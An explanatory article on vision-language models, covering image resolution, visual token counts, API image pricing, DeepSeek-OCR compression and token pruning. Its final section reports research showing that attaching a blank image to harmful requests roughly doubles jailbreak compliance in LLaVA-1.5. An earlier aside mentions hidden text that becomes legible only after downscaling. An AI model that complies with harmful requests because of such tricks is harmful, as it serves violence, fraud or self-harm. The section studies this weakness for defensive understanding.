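In another test, one object was at the centre of a 3 × 3 grid, and the model had to say in which direction a second object lay from it. Across 8,000 questions, the whole-image version did about equally well in every direction. The sliced version did worse when the second object was directly above, below, left or right of the centre than when it was in a corner, and its attention to objects in those four places was also lower. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the partitioning, though it is less obvious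 why the corners are not affected.

ShapeGrid probably overstates how much this matters to an ordinary user, who would notice a difference closer to the 2.1 points on general tests. *Loud and Clear* (Jo, Jang and Mo, 2026) tested different ways of giving a model the document pages that contained the answer to each question. Enlarging the whole page worked better than cutting it into 2 × 2 tiles at every token budget tested, on both sets of questions. But the tiled version left out the copy of the whole page that InternVL includes, so the test was harder on tiling than a test of InternVL's method would be.

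Sun and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed to encode a whole image. LLaVA-UHD v3 starts with smaller patches and merges them in blocks of 2 × 2 at several points inside the encoder, so the later layers have fewer vectors to process. The merging begins as a plain average, and training gradually gives the more informative patches more weight. The model scored about the same as Qwen2-VL across 15 tests and produced its first token in roughly half the time.

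### What extra resolution buys

Models can read documents more accurately when given far more visual tokens than most systems provide. Jo and colleagues examined five earlier systems that find relevant pages and pass them to a vision-language model. With a common image processor, the systems used between about 700 and 2,700 visual tokens per question. With the same model and pages, increasing the budget from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens raised accuracy on 1,623 questions from 65.74% to 80.96%.

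A larger image has sharper detail and also produces more tokens, so Jo and colleagues tested the two effects separately. They first shrank each page to a fixed size, which destroyed fine detail, and then enlarged the blurred result to different final sizes. Accuracy rose with the final size, even though enlarging the page restored no detail. With the final size fixed, accuracy also rose when less detail had been lost in the first step. So a model can have too few tokens to capture information that is still in the image. But using the extra tokens for repeated copies of a page helped less than enlarging it.

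Zhao and colleagues looked for a general rule. They tested 26 Qwen and InternVL models on four sets of questions about high-resolution images, with the longer side set to between 224 and 4,096 pixels, and fitted the share of wrong answers with

$$L(N,R)=e_\infty+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{R^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in the language model and $R$ is the number of visual tokens. The other letters are fitted constants, and $e_\infty$ is the error that remains however large $N$ and $R$ become. For Qwen the median $\beta$ was 0.17. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples the tokens. Since $4^{-0.17}$ is about 0.79, this reduces the last term by about a fifth and leaves the other two unchanged. The $\beta$ values for InternVL are much less certain because its token count barely varied.

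Larger images and models barely helped on many questions. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on each question across every image size and model size in a series. In 30.7% of cases, average accuracy was below 20%, and the probability of the right answer rose by only 0.014 from the quarter of configurations that used the least compute to the quarter that used the most. It rose by 0.239 in the 49.4% of cases in the middle range, and the remaining 20.0% were easy throughout. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so some of the hardest questions may have wrong answer keys or lead the models to make the same mistake.

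The type of question mattered more than the type of picture. The fitted floor $e_\infty$ was close to zero for most questions about reading text or identifying objects, so performance on these should keep improving with scale. It was 0.78 for questions that require reasoning about a scene in aerial or satellite photographs. The models evidently lack something for these questions that a sharper picture doesn't provide.

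### Choosing a size for each question

The resolution a model needs depends on what the user asks. A thumbnail may be enough to identify a dog's breed, but not to read the name on its collar. *CARES* (Kimhi, Shabtay and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small model that takes the question and a 384-pixel copy of the image, and picks a size before the main model processes either.

To train it, they put 80,000 questions to a vision-language model called Granite-Vision with each image at 384, 768 and 1,024 pixels on its longer side. The correct label was the smallest size that gave a good answer which larger sizes did not clearly improve. CARES learned to predict a probability $p_k$ for each size $r_k$, and the software resizes the image to the weighted average

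$$\tilde r=\sum_k p_k r_k$$

With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the longer side would be about 525 pixels.

For Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, Kimhi and colleagues report these scores at native resolution and with CARES, along with the reduction in the computation needed to process the input:

| Test | Native | CARES | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 85% |
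| ChartQA (charts) | 0.87 | 0.84 | 77% |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 84% |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 64% |
| SeedBench-2 (general questions) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 77% |
| MMMU (university exam questions) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 86% |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 82% |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 0.73 | 0.84 | 72% |
| MathVista (maths with figures) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 7% |

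Native resolution didn't improve scores on science diagrams or exam questions, and scores on everyday scenes were slightly higher without it. Scores on charts fell three points when CARES shrank the images. The average rose only because of an 11-point gain on infographics, which is suspiciously large for a method that only removes detail. Without that test, the average falls from about 0.80 to 0.795. InternVL3-8B kept its average of 0.77 with 64% less computation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, went from 0.69 to 0.68 at an estimated 55% lower cost.

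Kimhi and colleagues claim savings of up to 78% with performance preserved, but the 78% comes from a second version of CARES, and GPT-4o's average dropped to 0.66 with that version. CARES also stops at 1,024 pixels, and documents may need more. An A4 page of that height takes only 736 tokens in Qwen3-VL, and Jo and colleagues found large gains well above 1,000 tokens per question. The model scored 0.95 on reduced pages in DocVQA, but the questions there may be about larger print.

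*ViCO* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets the number of tokens separately for each tile. The researchers gave InternVL3.5 a second connector that reduces a tile to 64 tokens instead of 256. They trained the model on images with a random share of the tiles compressed, so that its answers would match those of a frozen copy that received every tile at 256 tokens. They then measured how much compressing each tile affected the answers, and trained a small network, the router, to predict which tiles could be compressed with little effect.

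Across nine tests, the version with 8 billion parameters compressed an average of 69.1% of tiles, which saves about 52% of the tokens. It kept 99.6% of its original performance. The router compressed 47% of the tiles in charts, compared with 81% on POPE, the test for invented objects. The largest loss was on MMMU, where the score fell from 73.4 to 71.9.

ViCO's router selects tiles to compress based only on their appearance, whereas CARES also takes the user's question into account. A nearly empty corner of a contract looks safe to compress, and usually is, unless the user asks about the small print there.

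## What the same image costs on the Claude, OpenAI and Gemini APIs

Alibaba published Qwen3-VL's design, so anyone can work out how many visual tokens it makes from an image. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mainly publish how they charge for their commercial models. Developers send requests to these models through an application programming interface (API) and pay for each input and output token. Each company converts an image into a number of input tokens for billing. The number of these billed tokens may differ from the number of vectors the model processes. The three conversion rules differ so much that the same screenshot can cost over twenty times as much at one company as at another.

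### The three rules

According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the company's guide for developers, Claude divides an image of width $w$ and height $h$ into squares of 28 by 28 pixels. Each square costs one token:

$$T=\left\lceil\frac{w}{28}\right\rceil\times\left\lceil\frac{h}{28}\right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up, so a strip five pixels wide at the edge adds as many tokens as a full column of squares. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 tokens per image and 2,576 pixels on the longer side. The other Claude models accept up to 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels. Claude shrinks larger images to the largest size that meets both limits, keeping their proportions.

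Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that an image usually reaches the token limit before the limit on side length. This can surprise developers. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels, so both sides are within the 1,568-pixel limit. But the page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so it is shrunk to 924 by 1,307 pixels for an older Claude model.

For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, OpenAI counts squares of 32 by 32 pixels and multiplies the result by 1.2:

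$$T=\left\lceil 1.2\times\left\lceil\frac{w}{32}\right\rceil\times\left\lceil\frac{h}{32}\right\rceil\right\rceil$$

The developer chooses a detail level, which determines how far OpenAI shrinks the image before counting squares. At "low", OpenAI shrinks the image to fit within 512 by 512 pixels, and at "high" to fit within 2,500 squares. "Original", the default, shrinks the image only if a side is longer than 65,535 pixels. OpenAI rejects any image that still needs more than 30,000 squares, or about 31 megapixels. On another model, GPT-5.4, "low" allows up to 6,144 squares and "high" only 2,500, so "low" can cost more.

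Gemini 3 and 4 give each image a token budget that doesn't depend on the image's size. Google's *Media resolution* lists the default as about 1,120 tokens, and developers can choose 280, 560 or 2,240 instead. A PDF page gets 560 by default, and Google says a higher setting rarely helps the model read standard documents.

### Two screenshots

A screenshot from a 4K monitor, at 3840 by 2160 pixels, has four times as many pixels as one from an ordinary 1920 by 1080 monitor.

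On Claude Opus 5.5, the smaller screenshot uses 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. The larger one would use 10,764 at full size, so Claude shrinks it to 2576 by 1449 pixels, which uses 92 × 52 = 4,784 tokens. On GPT-6 Astra's "original" setting, the smaller one has 60 × 34 = 2,040 squares and uses 2,448 tokens, while the larger one has 8,160 squares and uses 9,792 tokens. On the "high" setting, the smaller one keeps its size. The formula in the June 2026 version of OpenAI's guide *Images and vision* shrinks the larger one to 2104 by 1184 pixels, which gives 66 × 37 = 2,442 squares and uses 2,931 tokens.

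The table uses standard input prices from late 2026. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, the GPT-6 Astra price from OpenAI, and the Gemini prices from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Gemini 4 Argon's price doubled to $4 on 1 December, when a promotion ended, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's price is due to double on 1 January 2027.

| Model and setting | Price per million tokens | Tokens, 1920 × 1080 | Cost of 1,000 | Tokens, 3840 × 2160 | Cost of 1,000 |
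|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | 2,691 | $10.76 | 4,784 | $19.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | 1,560 | $1.56 | 1,560 | $1.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra, original (default) | $10.00 | 2,448 | $24.48 | 9,792 | $97.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | $10.00 | 2,448 | $24.48 | 2,931 | $29.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | $10.00 | 173 | $1.73 | 173 | $1.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, ultra high | $4.00 | 2,240 | $8.96 | 2,240 | $8.96 |
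| Gemini 4 Argon, default | $4.00 | 1,120 | $4.48 | 1,120 | $4.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | $0.75 | 1,120 | $0.84 | 1,120 | $0.84 |

Price per token doesn't reliably predict price per image. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both charge $4 per million tokens, but at default settings the 4K screenshot costs more than four times as much on Opus. Large images are expensive at GPT-6 Astra's default setting, where a 4000 by 3000 pixel phone photograph uses 14,100 tokens and costs 14 cents. The same photograph costs about 2 cents on Opus and less than half a cent on Argon.

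In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs $8 per million input tokens according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. Image costs fell by a fifth if OpenAI kept the same counting rule, but a new model can have a different multiplier.

### What shrinking removes

Opus 5.5 receives 45% of the 4K screenshot's pixels, GPT-6 Astra 30% at "high", and Haiku 4.5 14%. A letter 15 pixels tall in the original shrinks to about 10 pixels for Opus, 8 for Astra at "high" and under 6 for Haiku. At Astra's "low" setting, the letter is 2 pixels tall and illegible.

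Google publishes Gemini's token budget for an image but not the size to which it shrinks the image. If the default budget is spread evenly over the 4K screenshot, each token covers about 7,400 original pixels, or a square 86 pixels on a side. At the top setting, the square is still 61 pixels on a side, large enough to hold several small icons or a short word.

Developers can avoid part of the loss of detail from shrinking by cropping the image to the region that matters. They may not notice that they need to, because Claude's API by default shrinks most oversized images without an error message. An attacker can also exploit the shrinking by planting text that becomes legible only in the smaller copy.

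### Software that operates a screen

All three companies offer models that can operate a computer. The model receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as clicking a certain pixel. Software carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot.

Shrinking a screenshot can cause misplaced clicks even when the model recognises everything on the screen, because Claude gives coordinates for the image it processed. Suppose a button is 3,000 pixels from the left edge of the 4K screen and 1,500 from the top. In the copy that Opus 5.5 receives, the button is at about (2012, 1006), so a program that clicked at those coordinates on the real screen would miss it by almost 1,000 pixels horizontally. The program can correct for this by multiplying the coordinates by 1.49, but that also magnifies any error in the model's answer, and it doesn't help if an icon is too blurred for the model to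 recognise.

OpenAI therefore recommends "original" for computer use, and Google recommends its 2,240-token setting. Anthropic's API usually shrinks oversized images, but it rejects oversized screenshots from Claude's computer-use or browser tools, so the developer has to resize them and will know by how much. Even the highest setting doesn't make clicks fully reliable. Anthropic describes Claude's coordinates as approximate, and OpenAI says its models are weak at locating things precisely in an image.

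A long task also needs many screenshots, and the software may resend all the earlier ones at each step. In that case, a task with 50 screenshots of 1920 by 1080 pixels involves 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 image inputs, or 3.4 million tokens, which cost $13.72 on Opus 5.5. Prompt caching lowers this to about $1.33, because Anthropic charges 25% extra to store input for five minutes but only 5% of the normal price each time Opus 5.5 reuses it.

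### The computing behind the price

Once the vision encoder has finished with an image, the language model processes the whole input at once, in a stage called prefill that has to end before the reply can begin. Part of the work in prefill grows in proportion to the number of tokens $n$, because the model multiplies each token's vector by the same matrices. Attention grows with $n^2$. In a standard transformer with vectors of $d$ numbers, each layer needs roughly

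$$24nd^{2}+4n^{2}d$$

arithmetic operations, and the two terms are equal when $n=6d$. For Vicuna-7B, the language model in LLaVA-1.5, $d$ is 4,096, so attention would overtake the rest only at about 24,600 tokens. Doubling an image's height and width, from 2,500 tokens to 10,000, would increase the work about fivefold in a model of this size. The quadratic term matters more in long conversations. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input price for long prompts, whereas Anthropic charges its newer models' normal rate up to a million tokens, so prices follow computing costs only loosely.

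Images also take up memory. The model stores the keys and values of every token in every layer so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new word. In Vicuna-7B, with 32 layers and two bytes per number, this comes to

$$2\times 32\times 4{,}096\times 2\ \text{bytes}\approx 0.5\text{ MB}$$

per token. LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens take up 0.3 GB, and 2,691 tokens would take up 1.4 GB, compared with about 14 GB for the model's weights. Many newer models store much less per token, but the total still grows with the length of the input. Memory that one user's screenshots occupy is not available for other users' requests.

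### Measured energy and delay

The encoder's share of the computing resources used varies widely between models. In *Modality Inflation*, Moghadampanah, Rezaei Shahmirzadi and colleagues (2025) measured four open models, each with a language model of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on a single Nvidia A100 processor. They gave each model a 512-by-512-pixel image with a fixed text prompt, and compared this with giving its language model only text, with the same total number of tokens. Each reply was a single token.

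The image raised energy use by 17% in LLaVA-OneVision, 18% in InternVL3, 25% in LLaVA-1.5 and 94% in Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL also took 179% longer. Since the inputs with and without the image were equally long, these increases come mostly from running the encoder and leave out the energy and time needed to process the extra tokens an image adds.

Prefill can use much more energy. LLaVA-OneVision had the smallest overhead in the comparison, but it turned this small image into about 3,700 tokens. Its prefill alone used 95.8 joules and took 278 milliseconds, compared with 8.1 joules and 33 milliseconds for InternVL3. Qwen2.5-VL produced far fewer tokens, but its encoder used 20.8 joules, six times as much as LLaVA-1.5's. Using more energy did not reliably improve accuracy, since InternVL3 was among the lowest energy users of the four and had the highest average score, 73.6%.

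Moghadampanah and colleagues also varied the size of the image. LLaVA-1.5's energy use barely changed, as expected from its fixed token count. InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision used more energy at particular sizes, where their token counts jumped, and Qwen2.5-VL's energy use rose sharply above 1024 by 1024 pixels. Each additional image in a request used about 15 to 35 joules, depending on the model.

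Electricity is probably a small part of what a provider pays. A thousand images at 35 joules each use about 0.01 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than a cent at ordinary prices. Time on an expensive processor matters more, and image encoding underused the processor. With 32 requests at once, the A100 drew close to its limit of about 400 watts when processing text, but only 100 to 250 watts when encoding images. Lowering its clock speed by a quarter cut the energy InternVL3 needed for encoding by about a fifth and increased the encoding time from 0.16 to 0.18 seconds.

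These absolute figures don't carry over to commercial services, because the researchers used general-purpose research software and the leading closed models are probably much larger. The differences between the four models are more informative, because they show that token count alone can't predict the resources needed to process an image.

### Why a bill doesn't reveal the design

OpenAI charged for images by the tile on GPT-4o, its main model in 2024. The API shrank the image to fit within 2048 by 2048 pixels, then, if necessary, shrank it again to bring the shorter side down to 768. It covered the result with 512-pixel square tiles and charged 170 tokens for each, plus 85 for the image as a whole. Both screenshots shrink to 1365 by 768 pixels, which takes 3 × 2 tiles, so each cost 6 × 170 + 85 = 1,105 tokens.

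This looks like a description of a model that encodes tiles and a thumbnail, as InternVL does, but the token counts may reflect pricing rather than the number of vectors processed. For GPT-4o-mini, the small and cheap version, OpenAI used the same squares but charged 5,667 tokens for each, plus 2,833, so either screenshot came to 36,835 tokens. The smaller model probably did not process 33 times as many vectors. A contributor to *GPT-4o-mini Vision API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that OpenAI acknowledged the figure was intentional. It made an image cost the same on GPT-4o-mini as on the original GPT-4o, although text was far cheaper on GPT-4o-mini.

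The charge for an image can also change while the model keeps its name. OpenAI's guide gave GPT-5.4 mini a multiplier of 1.62 in June 2026 and 1.2 in October, which lowered the calculated token count for a 1024 by 1024 pixel image from 1,659 to 1,229. OpenAI may have cut the charge or corrected a mistake in the guide, and neither would require a change to the model.

Each of GPT-6 Astra's squares covers the same area as one visual token in Qwen3-VL, which merges patches in groups of four. OpenAI may use a similar design, or it may find 32 pixels a convenient unit for billing. The multiplier of 1.2 looks like a pricing decision, since a model can't produce 1.2 vectors per square.

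Anthropic comes closest to describing the model, because it calls its 28-pixel squares visual tokens. In 2025 it told developers to estimate the token count by dividing the number of pixels by 750, which gives 1,590 tokens for an image of 1092 by 1092 pixels. The current rule, which counts the squares, gives 1,521. The new rule may follow the model's real grid more closely, but it doesn't show whether Claude has a separate vision encoder or how many vectors reach the language model.

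## DeepSeek-OCR: how few tokens a page of text needs

A scanned A4 page takes up 3,796 visual tokens in Qwen3-VL, several times as many as its words would take up as text. In October 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a small model that reverses this. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, report that a picture of a page can take about a tenth as many tokens as its text and still allow a nearly complete transcription. (OCR stands for optical character recognition, the conversion of pictures of text into text.)

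The DeepSeek researchers hope to fit more of a long conversation in the context window by having software turn older messages into images. For that to work, a model has to read the images accurately and use their contents without writing everything out again, since a transcript takes up as many tokens as the original text.

### Where the token count falls

DeepSeek-OCR's encoder joins two existing vision networks with a compressor between them. It first splits an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. SAM, a network with 80 million parameters, processes these mostly with window attention, as in Qwen2.5-VL. Two convolutional layers then merge neighbouring vectors, each halving the grid's height and width, which leaves a 16 × 16 grid of 256 vectors. CLIP's image network, with 300 million parameters, then lets all the vectors attend to one another. This takes about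 65,000 comparisons per attention step, while the original 4,096 vectors would need nearly 17 million.

The language model that writes out the text has 3 billion parameters and uses about 570 million of them for each token. Users can save tokens by choosing a smaller image. An image 640 pixels square becomes 100 visual tokens, and one 512 pixels square becomes 64. In the 100-token mode, each visual token covers an area of an A4 page about 2 centimetres wide and 3 centimetres tall, which fits seven lines of 10-point type, and the lower-case letters are three or four pixels tall.

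### Accuracy at tenfold and twentyfold compression

Wei and colleagues tested these two modes on 100 English pages from the Fox benchmark. The compression ratio is the number of text tokens on the page divided by the number of visual tokens.

| Text tokens on the page | Pages | Precision with 100 visual tokens | Precision with 64 visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 98.5% (6.7×) | 96.5% (10.5×) |
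| 700–800 | 28 | 97.3% (7.5×) | 93.8% (11.8×) |
| 800–900 | 28 | 96.8% (8.5×) | 83.8% (13.2×) |
| 900–1,000 | 14 | 96.8% (9.7×) | 85.9% (15.1×) |
| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 91.5% (10.6×) | 79.3% (16.5×) |
| 1,100–1,200 | 8 | 89.8% (11.3×) | 76.4% (17.7×) |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 87.1% (12.6×) | 59.1% (19.7×) |

The main results are about 97% precision below tenfold compression, measured on 77 pages, and about 60% near twentyfold, measured on only four. At the same compression ratio, about 10.5, the model read short pages with 96.5% precision but longer ones with 91.5%. Wei and colleagues suggest that this is because longer pages have more complicated layouts. *LatentPress* (2026) puts the real token counts at 111 and 73, because the software adds a few special tokens, so the true ratios are 10% to 12% lower.

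Some documents need far more tokens. Wei and colleagues also measured edit distance on the OmniDocBench benchmark, where 0 means a perfect transcript and values close to 1 mean a useless one. With 100 image tokens per page, the edit distance was 0.085 for books but 0.744 for newspapers, which have 4,000 to 5,000 text tokens per page. For newspapers, it fell to 0.122 in a mode that adds tiles of 100 tokens each to a 256-token overview.

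### Text as images in ordinary models

Li, Lan and Zhou (2025), in *Text or Pixels?*, tried the idea on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, two general-purpose models, without extra training. They typeset a long passage as a single image, kept the question as text, and asked for a number hidden in the passage. For each image size, they looked for the longest passage for which accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the score on plain text.

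With a 600 by 800 pixel image, GPT-4.1-mini could process about 1,270 text tokens as 783 visual tokens, 38% fewer. With a 750 by 1,000 pixel image, Qwen2.5-VL could process about 2,370 text tokens as 998 visual tokens, 58% fewer. Accuracy was 97% to 99%, compared with 100% when the input was text. Qwen2.5-VL also answered faster from the image, in 3.35 seconds instead of 5.09.

Accuracy fell quickly once the passage was too long for the image, because the typesetting program had to shrink the letters to fit more text. A 600 by 1,000 pixel image could hold about 1,750 tokens, and accuracy was much worse at 3,000. Widening the image to 750 pixels increased its pixel count by a quarter and raised the token limit by a third.

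The passages repeated the same few sentences, so the number must have stood out. But the models did read it, because knowing English doesn't help in guessing a number. The models had more trouble when an answer depended on several facts. In a test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, images that used about half as many tokens lowered average accuracy from 91% to 83%. On questions that require three facts, accuracy fell from 87% to 59%. Li and colleagues call performance in this test stable, which is hard to reconcile with a 28-point drop.

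### Using the question to discard image tokens

DeepSeek-OCR compresses a page without using the user's question. A system that takes the question into account can discard much more. *LLaVA-Mini* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reduced LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens to one.

They had first removed the visual tokens from a few layers of LLaVA-1.5 at a time. Removing them from the first four layers cut the score on MMBench, a broad test, to 1.4, while removing them from layers 25 to 28 left it at 62.0. Evidently, most of the image information that the text tokens use reaches them in the early layers.

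LLaVA-Mini moves this step in front of the language model. A few extra transformer layers process all 576 visual tokens together with the question, and the question's tokens take in image information through attention. The software keeps the updated question tokens. Separately, a learned query $q$ condenses the visual tokens $h_i$ into a weighted average:

$$\hat h=\sum_{i=1}^{576} a_i h_i,\qquad a=\mathrm{softmax}(q\cdot h_1,\dots,q\cdot h_{576})$$

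The model also adds position information to $q$ and $h_i$ before comparing them. The language model receives $\hat h$ and the updated question. "One token" is a little misleading, since the question's tokens also carry visual information, and the model must repeat the mixing for each new question about the same picture. LLaVA-Mini performed about as well as LLaVA-1.5 across 11 image tests with 77% less computation.

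Token pruning is simpler: it drops some visual tokens and leaves the rest as they are. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Script*, present a method that needs no retraining. It scores each visual token by its similarity to the average of the question's tokens. Choosing only the highest scores would keep many near-copies of the same object, so Script looks for the set $I$ of tokens that maximises

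$$\prod_{i\in I} r_i\cdot\det(S_I)$$

Here $r_i$ is a token's relevance score and $S_I$ is the table of similarities among the chosen tokens. The determinant shrinks when two chosen tokens are alike. Another step looks for visual duplicates without using the question, and Script combines the two selections. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a successor of LLaVA-1.5, Script removed 88.9% of the visual tokens, and the model kept 96.88% of its original performance.

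Photographs are probably easier to prune than pages of text, because patches of sky are nearly interchangeable while patches of a contract usually contain different words. When Yang and colleagues dropped 90% of the tokens more or less at random, the model still scored 78.6% on POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image. It scored about 85% when they chose carefully which tokens to keep.

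### Reading the page or guessing it

Letters three pixels tall leave a lot to guesswork, and a language model is good at guessing words from their neighbours. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested how much DeepSeek-OCR relies on this. They typeset the text of 112 Fox pages as clean images, then made one version with absurd words in place of key nouns and verbs, and another with nothing but random strings of letters. The average precision was:

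| Text in the image | 64 visual tokens | 100 visual tokens | 256 visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd words | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

With absurd words, the model sometimes wrote what it expected instead of what was there. It turned "Squeaker" into "Square" and "rebound" into "rebroadcast".

Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from language patterns. The test with random letters probably overstates this. English is so predictable that a page of random letters contains several times as much information as an equally long page of prose, so any compression method would lose more of it. The absurd words are a fairer test, and with 256 tokens they lowered accuracy by less than one point.

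Heavy compression isn't the only cause of the drop on random text. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL fell from 98.7% on ordinary text to 56.8% on random letters. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional system that recognises letters separately from interpreting language, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%, so the random text was legible.

Two of the paper's other findings are weaker than they look. DeepSeek-OCR scored only about 20% on multiple-choice questions about the pages, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that compression destroys meaning. But it scored only 27.7% when given the plain text, and DeepSeek had never trained it to answer questions as a chatbot does. It also failed completely on images with more than about 8,500 to 10,500 text tokens, but splitting a long document across several images should avoid that limit.

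The DeepSeek team does not seem to have replied directly. In the same month, *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2026) introduced a successor that uses 256 to 1,120 visual tokens per page. That range excludes the 64- and 100-token modes, where the absurd words hurt performance most. The overall score on OmniDocBench rose from 87.36 to 91.09.

### Text that a model can read but not use

Accurate transcription doesn't guarantee correct answers. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) gave models images that contained only the passages needed to answer each question. With letters 15 pixels tall, Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed the answer correctly for 84% of the questions. It answered 66.4% of those questions correctly from its own transcript, but 55.7% from the image. The wrong answers were mostly other names or terms from the same passage.

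The gap was only 3.6 points for GPT-6.1, and Gemini 4 had none, though Shi tested these two models on just 90 questions. Shi's explanation is that models that reason before answering tend to start by quoting the text. When he made two open reasoning models skip this stage, their gaps rose to 11.2 and 13.1 points.

Reasoning takes output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. Ge (2026), in *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, compared text and images on long articles with multiple-choice questions. Four general-purpose models could tolerate compression of only 1.13 to 1.97 times before accuracy fell by more than a few points. They also wrote 1.5 to 2.5 times as much when they worked from images at these settings. If the text takes $P$ input tokens and leads to $D$ output tokens, images are cheaper when

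$$\frac{1-1/c}{r-1}>\frac{wD}{P}$$

where $c$ is the compression ratio, $r$ is the factor by which the output grows, and $w$ is the price of an output token relative to an input token. Take an article of 6,000 tokens and $w=5$. For Qwen3.8-27B ($c=1.36$, $r=2.14$), images save money only if the model would have written fewer than about 280 tokens when working from text. For Kimi K3 ($c=1.78$, $r=2.06$) the limit is about 500. In Ge's tests, images raised the bill by 26% for Qwen and lowered it by 15% for Kimi, while accuracy fell by 4.4 and 3.1 points.

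### Which misreadings matter most

If precision counts words, a page of 700 words read at 97% has about 20 mistakes. Many are harmless, and a language model's guesses can help, as when DeepSeek-OCR read the misspelling "ayreadl" as "already".

Names are riskier because a wrong name looks as plausible as the right one. Liang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-OCR a story of 2,500 text tokens in its 256-token mode, just under tenfold compression. The model changed a character's name from "Lin Mian" to "Lin Man" and "Xingfu Road" to "Yingxiu Road", and nobody could spot either mistake without the original.

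The problem is worse for numbers, because the surrounding words rarely determine a digit. A misread dose or payment is usually another valid amount, so nothing in the transcript shows the error. Coding agents have a similar problem with file paths, identifiers and line numbers, which *TraceLite* (2026) lists among the things they must recognise accurately. An error message will often reveal a wrong file path, but someone may take a wrong dose before anyone notices the mistake.

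*Visual Text Compression as Measure Transport* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing whether to give a model text or an image of that text. The rule makes text more likely to be chosen for tasks that depend on exact words or numbers. This helps only if the text is already digital. For a photographed prescription, it is safer to use a higher resolution and have a person or a conventional OCR program check the numbers.

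## A blank image: why adding a picture weakens refusals

Attaching a plain white image to a harmful request can make a model more willing to comply, even though the image contains no information about the request. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a blank image raised the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13% on HADES, a set of 750 harmful requests. The paper doesn't give the rate without the image, so it is unclear whether 28.13% means percentage points or a relative increase.

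*Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which introduced HADES, reports a compliance rate of 26.13% with text alone and 54.13% with a blank image of 500 by 500 pixels. Compliance roughly doubled, rising by 28.00 percentage points. A relative increase of 28.13% would have raised the rate only to about 33%, so the 28.13% figure must mean percentage points. The two papers' figures differ by 0.13 points, or one request in 750.

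The HADES requests cover violence, financial crime, privacy violations, self-harm and animal abuse, and compliance rose in every category. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) later ran the same comparison with 100 harmful requests and a different judge. LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 37% of them without an image and 76% with a blank one. With the blank image, it complied with every request it had complied with before, plus 39 more, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one test set.

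In LLaVA-1.5, even a plain white image puts 576 visual tokens before the user's request. Any attention weight on those tokens leaves less for the text, so the image changes the vector from which the model predicts the start of its reply. This doesn't explain why the change would make the model more likely to comply.

### What image training does to refusals

Developers usually build a vision-language model by taking a language model that has already had some safety training and training it further on images. Further training can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless text made language models comply with harmful requests more often. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) reports a similar weakening after image training in three vision-language models, each built on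 a different language model.

Li and colleagues also tested the language models their vision-language models were built on. Two of the models below were trained with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The percentages are compliance rates on HADES.

| Model | Language-model training | Original language model | With images added to training, text only | Same model, blank image |
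|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | All weights | 28.93% | 26.13% | 54.13% |
| LLaVA-1.5, LoRA version | Added matrices | 28.93% | 26.67% | 51.73% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Added matrices | 0.13% | 8.67% | 34.00% |
| MiniGPT-4 | None | 0.13% | 2.80% | 8.80% |

On text alone, LLaVA-1.5 complied with harmful requests slightly less often than Vicuna, the language model inside it. Its weights are also the same with or without an image. A general loss of safety therefore can't explain why adding a blank image doubled its compliance. MiniGPT-v2 did become less safe on text, but the blank image made a much larger difference.

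The loss could be limited to inputs that contain images, which would fit the numbers much better. In the second stage of LLaVA-1.5's training, all but about 40,000 of the 665,000 examples included an image. The model may have learned to answer whenever visual tokens are present, and applied this to harmful requests too.

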